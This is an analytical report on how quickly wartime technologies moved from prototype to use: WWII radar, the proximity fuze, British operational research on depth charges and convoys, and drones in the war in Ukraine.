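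The Type 271 was a radar for escort ships. Its first trial ship, the corvette HMS *Orchis*, tracked a surfaced submarine at 4,000 yards. Bournemouth University's *The Type 271 Radar* adds that the radar could detect a raised periscope at about 900 metres. Its main component was the magnetron. By the end of 1941, 18 months after GEC's prototype magnetron, GEC and a second manufacturer had made 2,000 of them.

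Part of the year between the flight trials and service in night fighters was spent improving the magnetron. Early magnetrons tended to jump between frequencies. In the second half of 1941, the Birmingham physicist James Sayers found that joining alternate segments of the copper block kept the frequency steady. In one comparison, this raised efficiency from 12 to 55 per cent. The centimetric sets that entered service in aircraft used the improved magnetron. A working prototype can therefore arrive long before a version good enough for combat, even when money is plentiful.

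### The Tizard Mission and the Radiation Laboratory

Britain lacked the factories to make full use of the magnetron. Early in 1940 Tizard suggested giving British military secrets to the United States and Canada in return for technical and industrial help. Even in wartime, British officials and politicians argued over the idea for months, and Churchill gave final approval only on 9 August, after the fall of France.

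Tizard's mission carried GEC's twelfth magnetron across the Atlantic in a metal deed box, and its members showed the device to American scientists on 19 September. It produced 10 kilowatts, about a thousand times the output of the tubes the US Navy had been using at short wavelengths. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories X-rayed it, found eight cavities where the drawings had six, and suspected a trick. Megaw explained by telephone that he had changed the design and forgotten to update the drawings. Bell delivered five working copies by 2 December, less than 11 weeks after the Americans first saw the device. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, wrote in his diary that the country could now start "two years ahead of where we were". This was a politician's impression after one conversation, but it is a useful contemporary estimate of how much time sharing the secret saved.

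In 1939 the Canadian government refused a request for $105,000 for radar research, and the National Research Council managed to find less than $6,000. Nobody in Canada had known of 10-centimetre magnetrons before September 1940, yet a Montreal company was making satisfactory ones by early February 1941. The war had made money available, but the company also had a finished British magnetron to copy.

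The American committee that later became OSRD set up a radar centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. Research began on 10 November 1940, months before there was a contract. In February 1941 a radar set on an MIT roof detected an aircraft two miles away. In March a set carried in a bomber detected ships at ten miles and a submarine at four. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 employees. It designed almost half of the radar deployed in the war, according to MIT News' *RadLab evolves into modern RLE*.

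In February 1941 the US Army asked for experimental sets for its aircraft, and the laboratory began making small "crash" batches itself. For larger orders, its staff had expected to give a manufacturer a rough working model and let the factory do the rest. This failed, Gross and Sampat write, because few companies had the equipment or experience to build radar, and those that did were busy with other war work. The hundreds of subcontractors that made the parts also needed specifications, test equipment and small trial orders before they could take on large ones, and some had to develop new ways of packing the product.

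To get radar designs into production, companies sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a set and prepare the drawings, then built and tested prototypes before starting a production line. Later in the war, factory engineers often joined a project at the start, and researchers stayed with it into production. By 1943 much of the laboratory's effort had moved from research to engineering, production and deployment.

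Hand-built sets could fill a gap while the factories prepared. The laboratory made 12 sets of H2X, a bombing radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, and American crews flew them to England in late 1943. The first production model followed in January 1944. The hand-built sets arrived a few months earlier at most and equipped only a dozen aircraft, but they gave crews a chance to learn before the main deliveries.

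### The proximity fuze

A proximity fuze makes a shell explode when it nears its target. Before the Second World War, anti-aircraft gunners usually had to set a timer before firing, and a small error in predicting the aircraft's position made the shell burst too early or too late. The new fuze contained a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. As the shell neared an aircraft, waves reflected from the aircraft combined with the fuze's own signal until they were strong enough to trigger the explosion. According to *The Proximity Fuze* (Howeth, 1963), the fuze's parts had to fit into a space about the size of a pint milk bottle and survive a shock 20,000 times the force of gravity.

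Britain began work on a proximity fuze in 1939 but had made little progress by September 1940, according to NavWeaps, a naval weapons website. The American effort began in August 1940 with Section T, a group led by the physicist Merle Tuve. The group studied and dropped acoustic, thermal, magnetic and other designs. A fuze with a light-sensitive cell was almost complete in early 1941, but the cell could not withstand the spin of the shell and would have worked only by day. From then on the Navy's contractors concentrated on radio fuzes.

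On 29 January 1942 the Navy fired a batch of proximity fuzes from a pilot production line over five miles of water, and 52 per cent exploded near the surface as intended. The Navy ordered pilot production at once, because even this fuze would protect a ship better than a barrage of timed shells. A peacetime buyer might have sent it back for more work. In August the cruiser USS *Cleveland* destroyed all three of its radio-controlled target aircraft with four bursts. By mid-November the Navy had 5,000 rounds ready and rushed them to the Pacific, where USS *Helena* used them to shoot down a Japanese bomber on 5 January 1943.

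The fuze took 29 months from the start of the American project to its first success in combat, but only a little over 11 months from the successful January test. The United States was at peace for the first 16 of those 29 months, while Britain, already at war, fell behind. American electronics companies seem to have mattered more here than being at war.

Testing continued despite the rush. Aircraft carried sample fuzes from California to a proving ground in Virginia every day. Kolakowski reports in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History of the VT Fuze* that 1.8 million of the 22 million fuzes made during the war (about 8 per cent) were used in tests. Section T's staff also inspected factories and shut down several whose parts were not good enough, according to Defense Media Network. Meanwhile, the price of a fuze fell from $732 in 1942 to $18 in 1945.

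According to Howeth, ships fired about 9,100 shells with proximity fuzes and 27,200 with timers in 1943, and the Navy credited the proximity fuzes with 51 per cent of hits on aircraft. These figures suggest that a proximity-fuzed shell was about three times as likely to score a hit. The comparison is imperfect, since ships may have saved the new shells for easier or more dangerous targets, but the difference is large.

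Secrecy then limited the fuze's use. Allied commanders feared that the enemy would recover an unexploded shell and copy it, so at first they allowed the fuze only over the sea. A similar fear delayed Britain's use of radar-jamming foil. The commanders relaxed the rule in 1944 to defend London against flying bombs, but did not approve the fuze for use against land targets on the Continent until October, according to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*. That was 21 months after its first combat success, nearly twice as long as the wait between the January 1942 test and combat. The commanders' decision caused the delay, since factories had already delivered almost two million fuzes by the end of 1943.

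### Other countries with early radar

Germany had highly developed radar by 1939 but was slow to connect it to its fighters. The German ace Adolf Galland later said that the British had guided their fighters all the way from take-off, while the Germans had "nothing of the kind". The US Department of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) attributes the German delay to competing agencies and research programmes that communicated badly, and Britain's success largely to direction and money from the Tizard Committee. Cortes (2026) argues in *Strategy of the Boffins* that British radar would have been impossible without the committee's scientists. That is hard to establish from one country's history, but the committee's chairman did start the Biggin Hill trials, which gave the RAF a way to guide its fighters that Germany lacked.

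The war also pushed German research in the wrong direction. In February 1940, the month of the Birmingham breakthrough, Hermann Göring ordered developers to stop work on centimetric radar and concentrate on longer wavelengths. Three years later the Germans recovered a British set from a bomber crashed near Rotterdam and quickly copied its magnetron, but they had started far too late.

Inventing the cavity magnetron gave a country only a limited advantage. Soviet engineers built one in 1936–37 that produced about 300 watts, but apparently no Soviet radar used it. A Japanese company had one producing 500 watts at 10 centimetres by 1939, before Randall and Boot began work on theirs. In 1941 the company built a prototype much like the first British ones, but it never manufactured it in quantity because it lacked factories and material for the magnets. Japan's wartime need for radar did not overcome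 these shortages.

The United States had the parts of an air-defence system before the war but had not combined them. Its navy detected an aircraft by radio in 1930, almost by accident, and with pulsed radar in 1936. Its army separately worked out how to direct fighters from the ground. In an exercise in North Carolina in October 1938, about 1,800 people at more than 300 observation posts reported every "enemy" aircraft that flew over. They used their eyes and ears because the army's radar was still a secret project in another branch. In February 1940 the army created a command of ten officers to plan a national system.

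On 7 December 1941 an American radar plotted the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor. Nobody used the plots to give a warning because there was no effective system for assessing them and reporting the results, according to Radar Pages. The US Navy had done better with radar on ships, where the operators were on board with the people who needed their information. The Navy had radar on 20 ships when the United States entered the war, according to the Naval Research Laboratory, which had developed the sets.

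War then brought recruits and money, but the American army still needed time to train people. Its first class of 14 aircraft controllers graduated in August 1942, eight months after Pearl Harbor. Some students came from banks and the stock exchange, because few former pilots were available. Of the 486 students who took the course in guiding fighters at night, only 187 passed.

The equipment was also slow to arrive, even though it was a proven British design that the RAF had been using since 1940. The army ordered copies of the British night-interception radar from Canada in May 1941. The first ones could not measure height, so controllers could not use them for interceptions, and by June 1942 the army had received only ten of an improved model. From late 1941, General Electric had a British set to copy, but its version did not begin to reach units until the spring of 1943, roughly a year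 and a half later.

### How much of the speed came from war

Chain Home took 45 months to go from a working prototype to regular use. Centimetric radar took about 20 months to get from GEC's prototype into night fighters, and the proximity fuze reached combat in 11. Both wartime projects took less than half as long as Chain Home, but war may not explain the whole difference, because they also required less new work. Chain Home needed new stations, a new profession of radar operators and a new way of commanding fighters. Night fighters with centimetric radar joined a control network that already existed, and the fuze fitted guns that ships already had. Inexperienced crews could also use the fuze. About 90 per cent of the *Cleveland*'s gun crews were new recruits on their first ship when they shot down three targets with it.

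The time spent waiting for money is easier to separate from the time spent building in the case of the SCR-268, an American radar that directed searchlights and anti-aircraft guns. It was ready for operational use in May 1939. Congress provided $1 million for a production contract in August 1940, after the fall of France, and the first factory-built sets arrived in February 1941. Fifteen of those 21 months passed before the money came, although the army had a few laboratory-built sets in the meantime. One radar cannot represent all of them, but this is the pattern to expect if emergencies speed up fielding mainly by removing the wait for funds. The United States was still at peace when the factory-built sets arrived, so fear of war was enough to shorten the wait.

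Preparation before the war also contributed to the speed. GEC had opened its Wembley laboratories in 1922, and Megaw had worked with French engineers on magnetrons for five years. Oliphant's Birmingham group, which included Randall and Boot, had studied radar at a Chain Home station just before the war. Manufacturers of miniature electronic parts for the fuze could start from those used in hearing aids. Because these people already had the skills, the war could lead them to drop other work and share what they knew within weeks.

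Judging from these cases, war, or the fear of it, probably saved a year or more of waiting on a project that was nearly ready. It saved much less time on production and training, as the American attempt to copy Britain's night-interception system shows. Britain's largest advantage in 1940 was that it had started early enough to have finished the slow stages.

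## What did operational research add to new equipment?

Operational research is the scientific study of data from real operations to improve how armed forces use their equipment. In the Second World War, it helped Britain most in the last stages of fielding, when units had a new device but were still learning to use it well. Some of the gains were large, but they took longer than popular accounts suggest, and better weapons and sensors were arriving at the same time.

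### From radar stations to gun sites

Operational research grew out of radar. Its first examples were the Biggin Hill trials and the Bawdsey filter room, where the RAF learned to direct fighters before the war. A. P. Rowe, who ran the Bawdsey research station, seems to have coined the name in 1938, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963). One of his teams found that Chain Home radar gave such erratic direction readings that plotters did better to locate aircraft by finding where two stations' distance measurements crossed. It also found that RAF operators with six months of daily practice read the radar better than the scientists did.

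In 1939 Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, asked for a team of these scientists to stay permanently at his headquarters. Hardly anyone in the RAF yet understood radar, and the service's technical officers tended to care more about the equipment than about the effects of using it. From October the scientists examined almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. When mass raids overloaded the reporting system in the late summer of 1940, the scientists tested how much traffic each operator and plotter could handle, to find which part was limiting the system. They then pressed Fighter Command to divide the work of its central filter room among regional ones.

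Pooling evidence in this way matters most when each unit sees little action. An aircrew hunting submarines met one about once in a tour of duty, so it could hardly learn from its own mistakes. An analyst at headquarters, however, could compare hundreds of attacks by different crews. The analysts did not need to be weapons experts. Fighter Command's section included several botanists and a mineralogist who became its authority on aligning aircraft guns. By March 1945 the RAF had about 200 scientific officers doing this work.

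In September 1940 the physicist Patrick Blackett, who had sat on Tizard's air-defence committee, formed an operational research group for the army's anti-aircraft guns. Its physiologists, mathematicians and surveyors spent many nights at gun sites during the raids on London. The gun crews used a small radar to help them aim at bombers they could not see. Blackett's group found that even a carefully adjusted set gave wrong readings if the ground around it sloped or if there were metal huts nearby. Laying mats of wire netting around the receiver solved the problem by giving it a level and electrically uniform surface. Laboratory tests of the radar alone would not have revealed this fault, because it came from the site where the set was installed.

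The gunners badly needed the help. For each aircraft they claimed to have destroyed in the first 14 months of the war, heavy-gun crews defending south-eastern England fired 298 shells when they could see the target and 2,444 when they could not, according to the 6th Anti-Aircraft Division's *Some Problems and Achievements of Anti-Aircraft Gunnery during the Battle of Britain* (1941). Across Anti-Aircraft Command, the German switch to heavy night raids on London raised the number of rounds fired per claimed aircraft, for guns of all types, from 232 in August 1940 to 1,798 in September. The true figures were probably higher, since the official historian who reprinted the report found that all air defences exaggerated their successes in busy periods.

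Air Marshal Sholto Douglas, Dowding's successor, wrote in The London Gazette (1948) that the guns' performance at night "quickly improved" early in 1941. They soon needed fewer rounds per aircraft in the dark than British gunners had needed in daylight at the end of the First World War. Douglas's account confirms the improvement but gives no figure for it.

Much else was changing at the same time. More radar sets were reaching the guns, and a new attachment let the sets measure a bomber's height. The number of heavy guns rose from 1,200 in July 1940 to 1,691 by May 1941, according to a wartime despatch in The Gazette. Crews were also gaining experience. Blackett's group therefore deserves some of the credit, but these figures don't show how much.

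Some changes in method failed. Late in 1940 Douglas and the army's anti-aircraft commander, Frederick Pile, grouped their existing searchlights in threes to give a stronger light. The wider gaps between the groups cancelled out the benefit, but they didn't go back to single lights until September 1941, most of a year later, as Douglas recorded in The Gazette.

Analysts could also change what a force counted as success, which Rosen considers the first step in wartime innovation. Anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships looked like a waste because they shot down the attacker in only 4 per cent of attacks. But ships that fired at bombers in level flight had a 10 per cent chance of being sunk, compared with 25 per cent for ships that did not fire, according to Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018), a popular account. The ships that fired may have differed in other ways, such as having more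 warning. Even so, survival was the better measure, because the guns were there to protect the ship.

### Why depth charges missed

Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that protected shipping, began the war with a 100-pound anti-submarine bomb that hardly worked. In December 1939 one of its aircraft mistakenly attacked a British submarine, HMS *Snapper*. According to the historian Baxter, the bomb hit the base of the conning tower and broke four light bulbs. Coastal Command then borrowed the Navy's 450-pound depth charge, a canister that explodes at a chosen depth, but aircraft could not safely drop it from above about 150 feet or at more than 150 knots. A purpose-built 250-pound charge solved that problem, but its explosive was weak.

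When Blackett moved to Coastal Command in 1941, he brought in another physicist, E. J. Williams, to find out why its aircraft sank so few U-boats. Williams examined 215 attacks made up to May 1941 and found that only two, or about 1 per cent, had certainly sunk a U-boat. Another 2.5 per cent had probably sunk one, and 15 per cent had damaged one.

Aircrews had been setting their depth charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet, but even a charge at the right depth would almost always miss, because the crew could not see which way the U-boat had gone. They chose that depth because a U-boat had, on average, been out of sight for about 50 seconds when the aircraft arrived. Diving at about two feet per second, it should have been about 100 feet down. At six knots, it would also have moved about 500 feet sideways in that time, and a charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet.

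The average also hid the best targets. In about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Crews knew where these boats were, but the charges exploded too far beneath them. This table assumes a lethal radius of 20 feet and a charge directly above or below the boat.

| Depth setting (feet) | Depths at which the charge could sink a U-boat (feet) |
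|---|---|
| 150 | 130–170 |
| 100 | 80–120 |
| 50 | 30–70 |
| 25 | 5–45 |

Williams estimated that a U-boat at or near the surface was about ten times as valuable a target as one that had been under for longer. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a charge set to the right depth has a 10 per cent chance of sinking a boat near the surface and a 1 per cent chance of sinking a deeper one. In 100 attacks, 40 of them on boats near the surface, the shallow setting would sink four boats on average and the deep setting 0.6. It therefore made sense to use the shallow setting, even though that meant giving up on most of the U-boats that had already dived. Williams predicted that the share of successful attacks would rise tenfold, to between 10 and 20 per cent.

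Others had noticed the problem before Williams. A paper of December 1939 pointed out that many U-boats were on or near the surface when attacked, and the command's staff knew that these were the targets that mattered. Williams persuaded the Admiralty to act by supplying the numbers.

### A year's wait for a fuse

The Admiralty's anti-submarine committee accepted Williams's report in the summer of 1941 and changed the setting to 50 feet as a first step. According to a teaching page from Lancaster University, fuse errors made the charges explode at about 65 feet, which was still too deep for a surfaced boat. The existing fuse, known as a pistol, could not work at 25 feet, and one that could was not ready until July 1942. Blackett later described the change as small and simple. The analysis may have been quick, but carrying out the advice took about a year because it required a new component.

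Torpex, an explosive about 50 per cent more powerful under water than the old filling, reached Coastal Command at almost the same time. The research section had pressed for it because the chance of destroying a U-boat grows with the cube of the charge's lethal radius, so a radius 20 per cent larger would make a kill about 75 per cent more likely. Philip Joubert, the head of Coastal Command, asked for the main ingredient in September 1941, but Bomber Command wanted it for its bombs. The first Torpex charges arrived in April 1942, and by June Coastal Command was receiving about 600 a month.

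In the second half of 1942, 7 per cent of attacks sank a U-boat, up from 1 per cent in the earlier period. Popular accounts credit the shallower depth-charge setting with multiplying kills by five, or by seven according to Naval Gazing. The rise matches the larger figure, but the earlier rate is based on only two sinkings. Two more would have reduced the improvement to less than fourfold, and counting the "probable" sinkings in the earlier period would reduce it to twofold. The Air Ministry gives no separate figure for the depth setting. It reports that the success rate against visible U-boats rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944, but this much larger increase also reflects three years of other improvements.

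The British began filling their depth charges with a new explosive, Torpex, and changed the depth setting within three months of each other, so the results can't show how much each change contributed. Joubert judged in 1942 that the new setting had probably helped at least as much as Torpex, which is a reasonable guess. After the war, Blackett said that captured U-boat crews had believed the British had a powerful new explosive, when the British had only changed the depth setting. Baxter points out that the prisoners were right about the explosive and that Blackett himself had lobbied for it.

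### Bigger bombs or better aim

Joubert had hoped for 20 per cent, and he blamed the weapon and wanted a 600-pound bomb. The analysts thought the crews were missing, but the crews denied it and believed their errors were only about 20 yards. Photographs of attacks showed that the typical error along the line of flight was 50 to 60 yards. The charges tended to land about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower because crews had learned to allow too much for the U-boat's forward movement.

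This evidence also led the research section to reverse some of its advice. Aircraft dropped their charges in a row called a stick, and in 1941 Williams had recommended placing them closer together. A stick of six charges 36 feet apart is 180 feet long. If its centre falls 180 feet beyond the target, even the nearest charge misses by 90 feet. With 100 feet between charges, the stick is 500 feet long and reaches back past the target. The analysts calculated that this wider spacing would raise the share of successful attacks from 19 to 26 per cent, and Coastal Command adopted it in March 1943.

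The 600-pound bomb went ahead anyway, after a meeting that nobody from the research section attended. It sank one U-boat in 1943, while aircraft with Torpex depth charges sank most of the 84 that Coastal Command destroyed that year. By the end of the war, the command had used the large bomb in only 28 attacks and the Torpex charge in 1,170. The bomb shows the kind of development effort that analysts could save, since the problem it was meant to solve was mainly one of aim.

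Other cheap changes helped crews find targets. In about 60 per cent of sightings up to May 1941, the U-boat had seen the aircraft first and was already diving or submerged. Many aircraft were still painted black for night bombing. White paint on the undersides and flanks made them harder to see against a cloudy sky, and Coastal Command had adopted it by the end of 1941. The analysts supported the idea, though one of the command's groups had already asked to try a lighter colour. They also found, according to Walton, that the weakest 15 per cent of each class of trainee radar operators never went on to detect a U-boat, and they introduced tests to remove such trainees.

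### Why larger convoys lost fewer ships

In the Atlantic, merchant ships sailed in convoys protected by warships. Royal Navy doctrine was to avoid very large convoys, partly for fear of giving the enemy too many targets at once. Blackett, who moved to the Admiralty in January 1942, found that the number of ships lost from a convoy hardly depended on its size.

American analysts found the same pattern. *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) collects the US Navy's studies, and its chapter *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* covers 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The escort and loss figures in this table come from that chapter. The last two columns apply them to an imaginary 1,200 ships, using the midpoint of each size range.

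| Ships in convoy | Average escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Convoys needed for 1,200 ships | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |

A ship in one of the largest convoys therefore faced a little over a third of the risk of a ship in one of the smallest. U-boats could sink only so many ships in one attack, whatever the convoy's size. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards could cross only three or four columns of ships, so adding more columns did not give it more chances to hit. Large convoys were also only a little easier to find. The American analysts estimated that the distance at which a submarine could detect a convoy grew roughly with the cube root of the number of ships. By that rule, a submarine could detect a convoy of 64 ships from four times as far away as a single ship, but with one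 convoy to find instead of 64 separate ships, submarines would make one-sixteenth as many contacts.

Larger convoys also make better use of escorts. Suppose that each ship needs an area *a* of sea and that *N* ships sail in a circle. The area of the convoy is *Na*, but its perimeter is

*P* = 2√(π*aN*)

A convoy with three times as many ships has a perimeter only about 1.7 (√3) times as long. Three convoys of 20 ships with six escorts each could combine into one convoy of 60 with 18 escorts. Eleven escorts could guard the perimeter at least as closely as before, leaving seven free to hunt submarines. If all 18 stayed on the perimeter, each would have about 42 per cent less of it to cover.

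The largest convoys in the table had hardly more escorts than the smallest, so this geometry does not explain the losses there. It does show how the Allies could gain even more by pooling their escorts. In attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942, each U-boat in a pack sank an average of 0.88 ships when the convoy had about three escorts, and 0.34 when it had about eleven. McCue, reviewing *Blackett's War*, notes that Blackett reached his conclusion from the statistics and another analyst later added the argument about perimeters.

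Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself which size he would choose if his own children had to cross the Atlantic. The Navy took his advice, which required no new ships or weapons. But larger convoys can crowd the docks and keep ships in port longer. If a ship spends ten days at sea and its time in port rises from 15 days to 20, each round trip takes 30 days instead of 25. The fleet then carries about a sixth less cargo, and when there are few U-boats about, that loss could outweigh the sinkings avoided.

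Convoy losses later fell sharply, but not only because convoys were larger. By the spring of 1943 the Allies were again reading German naval signals, and they had more escorts, centimetric radar, better equipment for locating U-boats by their radio transmissions, and more aircraft that could reach the middle of the ocean. Air cover alone made a large difference. In late 1942, U-boats following convoys torpedoed an average of 0.60 ships a day when aircraft were present and 1.75 when they were not. The statistics also came from small numbers of sinkings, as the American analysts acknowledged. The case for larger convoys is strong because the data and the geometry agree, but neither shows how much of the fall in losses was due to convoy size.

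### Advice that commanders could refuse

Military staffs rarely knew which questions to ask, so an analyst who only answered requests would have missed some of the largest gains. Blackett noticed the importance of convoy size while studying the value of escorts, and he later wrote that "the really vital problems were found by the operations research groups themselves". To find such problems, the scientists had to work close to the people making decisions. When Fighter Command's section briefly moved away from headquarters in 1943, the quality of its work soon fell.

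Commanders could also reject the scientists' advice. Blackett and Williams wanted more long-range bombers to hunt U-boats, especially in the Bay of Biscay, which the boats crossed to and from French ports. Bomber Command wanted the same aircraft for raids on Germany. John Slessor, who took over Coastal Command in February 1943, strengthened the Biscay patrols but would not take aircraft from the bombing campaign. He later objected that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums". McCue thinks events mostly supported the scientists.

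The analysts were sometimes wrong. They promoted one low-level bombsight that failed, and in 1941 they were pessimistic about the only one that eventually succeeded. Their forecasts for finding U-boats at night in the Bay were also too optimistic. Slessor rightly noted that an enemy can change the conditions on which a calculation depends, but this is a reason to repeat the calculation rather than do without it.

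Timing also mattered. The RAF's research section in the Middle East reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein, when the most intense part of the desert air campaign was over. According to the Air Ministry, the German armed forces had no equivalent organisation. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, did not turn to scientists for better submarines until the summer of 1943. This fits Murray's warning that armed forces learn from combat only if they are willing to.

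Sternhell and Thorndike concluded that both sides changed their weapons and tactics so much during the campaign that no other conclusion "retains its validity for very long". For example, Allied aircraft sank 28 U-boats in and near the Bay of Biscay between May and the first week of August 1943, mostly boats crossing on the surface by day. On 5 August the U-boats went back to crossing submerged by day. That month 32 crossed the Bay without loss, and in September only two of the 60 that crossed were sunk.

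## How fast do drones change in the war in Ukraine?

Ukrainian and Russian forces modify their drones every few weeks or months, but a new kind of drone has usually taken one to three years to go from its first working version to mass use. Most of the speeds people quote for this war refer to the modifications rather than the fielding of new kinds of drone. Even three years is short compared with the eleven that GAO found for large American programmes, although a small drone is far simpler than a submarine or a fighter.

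Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) estimates from interviews and open sources that drones caused under 10 per cent of casualties at the front that year and more than 70 per cent by 2025. In *August in Ukraine* (2026), Burke reports a Ukrainian claim that drones now inflict 97.8 per cent of Russian casualties. He also heard that many drones never reach their target or fail to explode, that bad weather limits them, and that a modern tank can survive 10 to 20 hits.

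### Camera drones, FPV drones and jamming

In the spring of 2022, Ukrainian troops used the Mavic, a civilian camera drone made by the Chinese company DJI, to find Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. The drones needed little development because Ukrainian forces had used DJI models since 2014 and anyone could buy one. Russia responded with large truck-mounted jammers. By the autumn, Ukrainian units had added signal amplifiers, separate antennas and second batteries.

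The FPV (first-person view) drone came into use early in 2023. It is a small drone that a pilot steers through live video from its camera, usually into the target with an explosive attached. At $300 to $400 each, FPV drones gave units that could already see the enemy a cheap way to strike. By late 2024 Ukraine had built them into its assault formations on a large scale, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian army study that draws on 38 interviews. Ukrainian firms had made a few thousand FPV drones in 2022, so the move to large-scale use took about two years.

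A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that connects a drone to its pilot. During 2023, jammers shrank from systems weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that a vehicle or a soldier could carry. Drone makers responded by changing frequencies. In 2023, most FPV drones used bands around 868 and 915 megahertz. Over the next two years, the frequencies in use spread to a range from 300 to 1,200 megahertz.

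This works because a jammer has limited power. The noise that reaches a drone on any one frequency is roughly proportional to *P*/(*Br*²), where *P* is the jammer's power, *B* is the width of the band it covers and *r* is its distance from the drone. The distance at which the noise drowns out the pilot's signal is therefore proportional to √(*P*/*B*). As an invented example, suppose a jammer covering 20 megahertz protects a vehicle out to 100 metres. Spreading the same power over the 900 megahertz between 300 and 1,200 would shrink that distance by a factor of √45, to about 15 metres. An army can buy more jammers instead, but Molloy found that neither widening the band nor adding jammers had closed the gaps along the front.

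Video links changed too. Soldiers with a portable receiver could watch an early FPV drone's analogue video and see where the drone was heading. Digital links that hop between frequencies made the video much harder to intercept.

### Drones on a cable

Drone makers also built fibre-optic drones, which don't use radio. Each drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back. There is no radio link to detect or jam, and the picture stays clear inside buildings and cellars. But the spool makes the drone heavier, slower and easier to shoot down, and the cable can catch on trees.

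Ukrainian engineers built such a drone in 2022 but could not afford to make many. One developer told Molloy that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, the 10-kilometre spool that one Ukrainian team mostly used in 2025 would have cost $20,000. Prices later fell to about $300 for a 50-kilometre spool before rising again.

The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov documented a Russian fibre-optic drone on 7 March 2024. Molloy writes that Ukrainians reproduced it a week later, but *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, says Kyiv did not at first see a need for such drones. The first model Russia deployed at scale came from a volunteer project run by the political scientist Aleksey Chadaev. The drone reached Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, after Ukrainian troops had crossed the border there. Desmarais (2024)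 reported that the governor of Russia's Novgorod region claimed Russian forces were using it on a large scale.

Kursk suited Russia's fiber-optic drones because the Ukrainian force there depended on a single road. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) reports that Ukraine lost 25 per cent more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. The drones helped to cut the supply route, but Russia was also using guided bombs and North Korean troops, so the drones don't fully explain Ukraine's losses and withdrawal.

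Accounts differ on when Russia's fibre-optic drones arrived. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise* dates their first combat use to autumn 2024, while Kostiuk and colleagues date the increase in Russian production to that November. These dates may refer to different steps, with trials in March, concentrated use in August and large-scale production in November. Fibre-optic drones made up about 15 to 20 per cent of Russia's FPV drones at the time of the RBC-Ukraine article.

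Ukraine took much longer to field its copy of the fibre-optic drone than to make it. In March 2025, a year after Beskrestnov's discovery, the commander of a leading drone regiment estimated that only one in ten Ukrainian drone units was using fibre-optic drones effectively. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* describes a team that had received its first ones late that winter and was still testing designs from several manufacturers. Production surged by the middle of 2025, and within months Ukraine had approved more than 80 designs. Fielding therefore took about 15 months from the first copy, or three years from Ukraine's own first version.

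The defences against these drones were low-tech. Both armies hung nets over supply roads and soldiers carried shotguns, although some Russian pilots flew their drones in under the nets.

### Drones that hunt other drones

Russia also attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on their targets. It launched more than 54,000 drones of this type in 2025, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. A Shahed costs at least $35,000, but a Patriot missile that can shoot it down costs over $3 million. Ukraine's cheaper defence was the interceptor drone, which chases a Shahed and destroys it in the air. A common model, the Sting, costs about $2,300, so Ukraine could use 15 on one Shahed and still spend less than Russia.

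Around 2023, a Ukrainian drone instructor proposed using FPV drones to destroy fixed-wing drones in the air, but soldiers thought it was impossible. A Ukrainian unit did it for the first time in February 2024. Late that year, the Russians began adding jammers and cameras to some of their drones. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) reports that by September 2025 they were mass-producing the Supercam drone with a sensor that detected an approaching interceptor and made the drone swerve.

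Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025. Early in 2026 it was producing or supplying between 1,000 and 1,500 a day, depending on the source, and in February interceptors accounted for 70 per cent of the Shaheds downed around Kyiv. Crews needed radar to find targets in the dark, and had to learn to read it as well as fly the drones. An interceptor built to catch a Shahed is unsuitable against slow reconnaissance drones, so one brigade uses 14 types.

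By spring 2026 the system was working on a large scale. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types by May, and that Russian launches then fell noticeably. Russia was already preparing faster, jet-powered Shaheds. By the paper's count, it launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. It launched more than 2,730 in September. The August figure is uncertain because Ukraine's prime minister gave only about 530, well below the July count.

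Eight Ukrainian manufacturers had said the previous winter that their interceptors were ready for jet drones. *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the interceptors were not ready in combat and that speed alone was not enough. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine shot down about 55 per cent of the jet drones in September. In October a third still got through. Over 13 days in November, Ukraine demonstrated six ways of stopping them, from a laser to the cannon of an F-16 fighter. *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) notes that a presidential adviser thought it too early to discuss mass production of the laser.

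Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of Russia's jet drones in one week in late November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The other 255 were not shot down, which implies that Russia launched about 1,100 that week. At that rate, roughly 1,090 a month would get past the defences, compared with about 1,230 in September. Ukraine had greatly improved its defences in two months, but Russia had offset most of the gain by launching more drones.

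This table compares the two cases. "First use" means the first documented use in combat.

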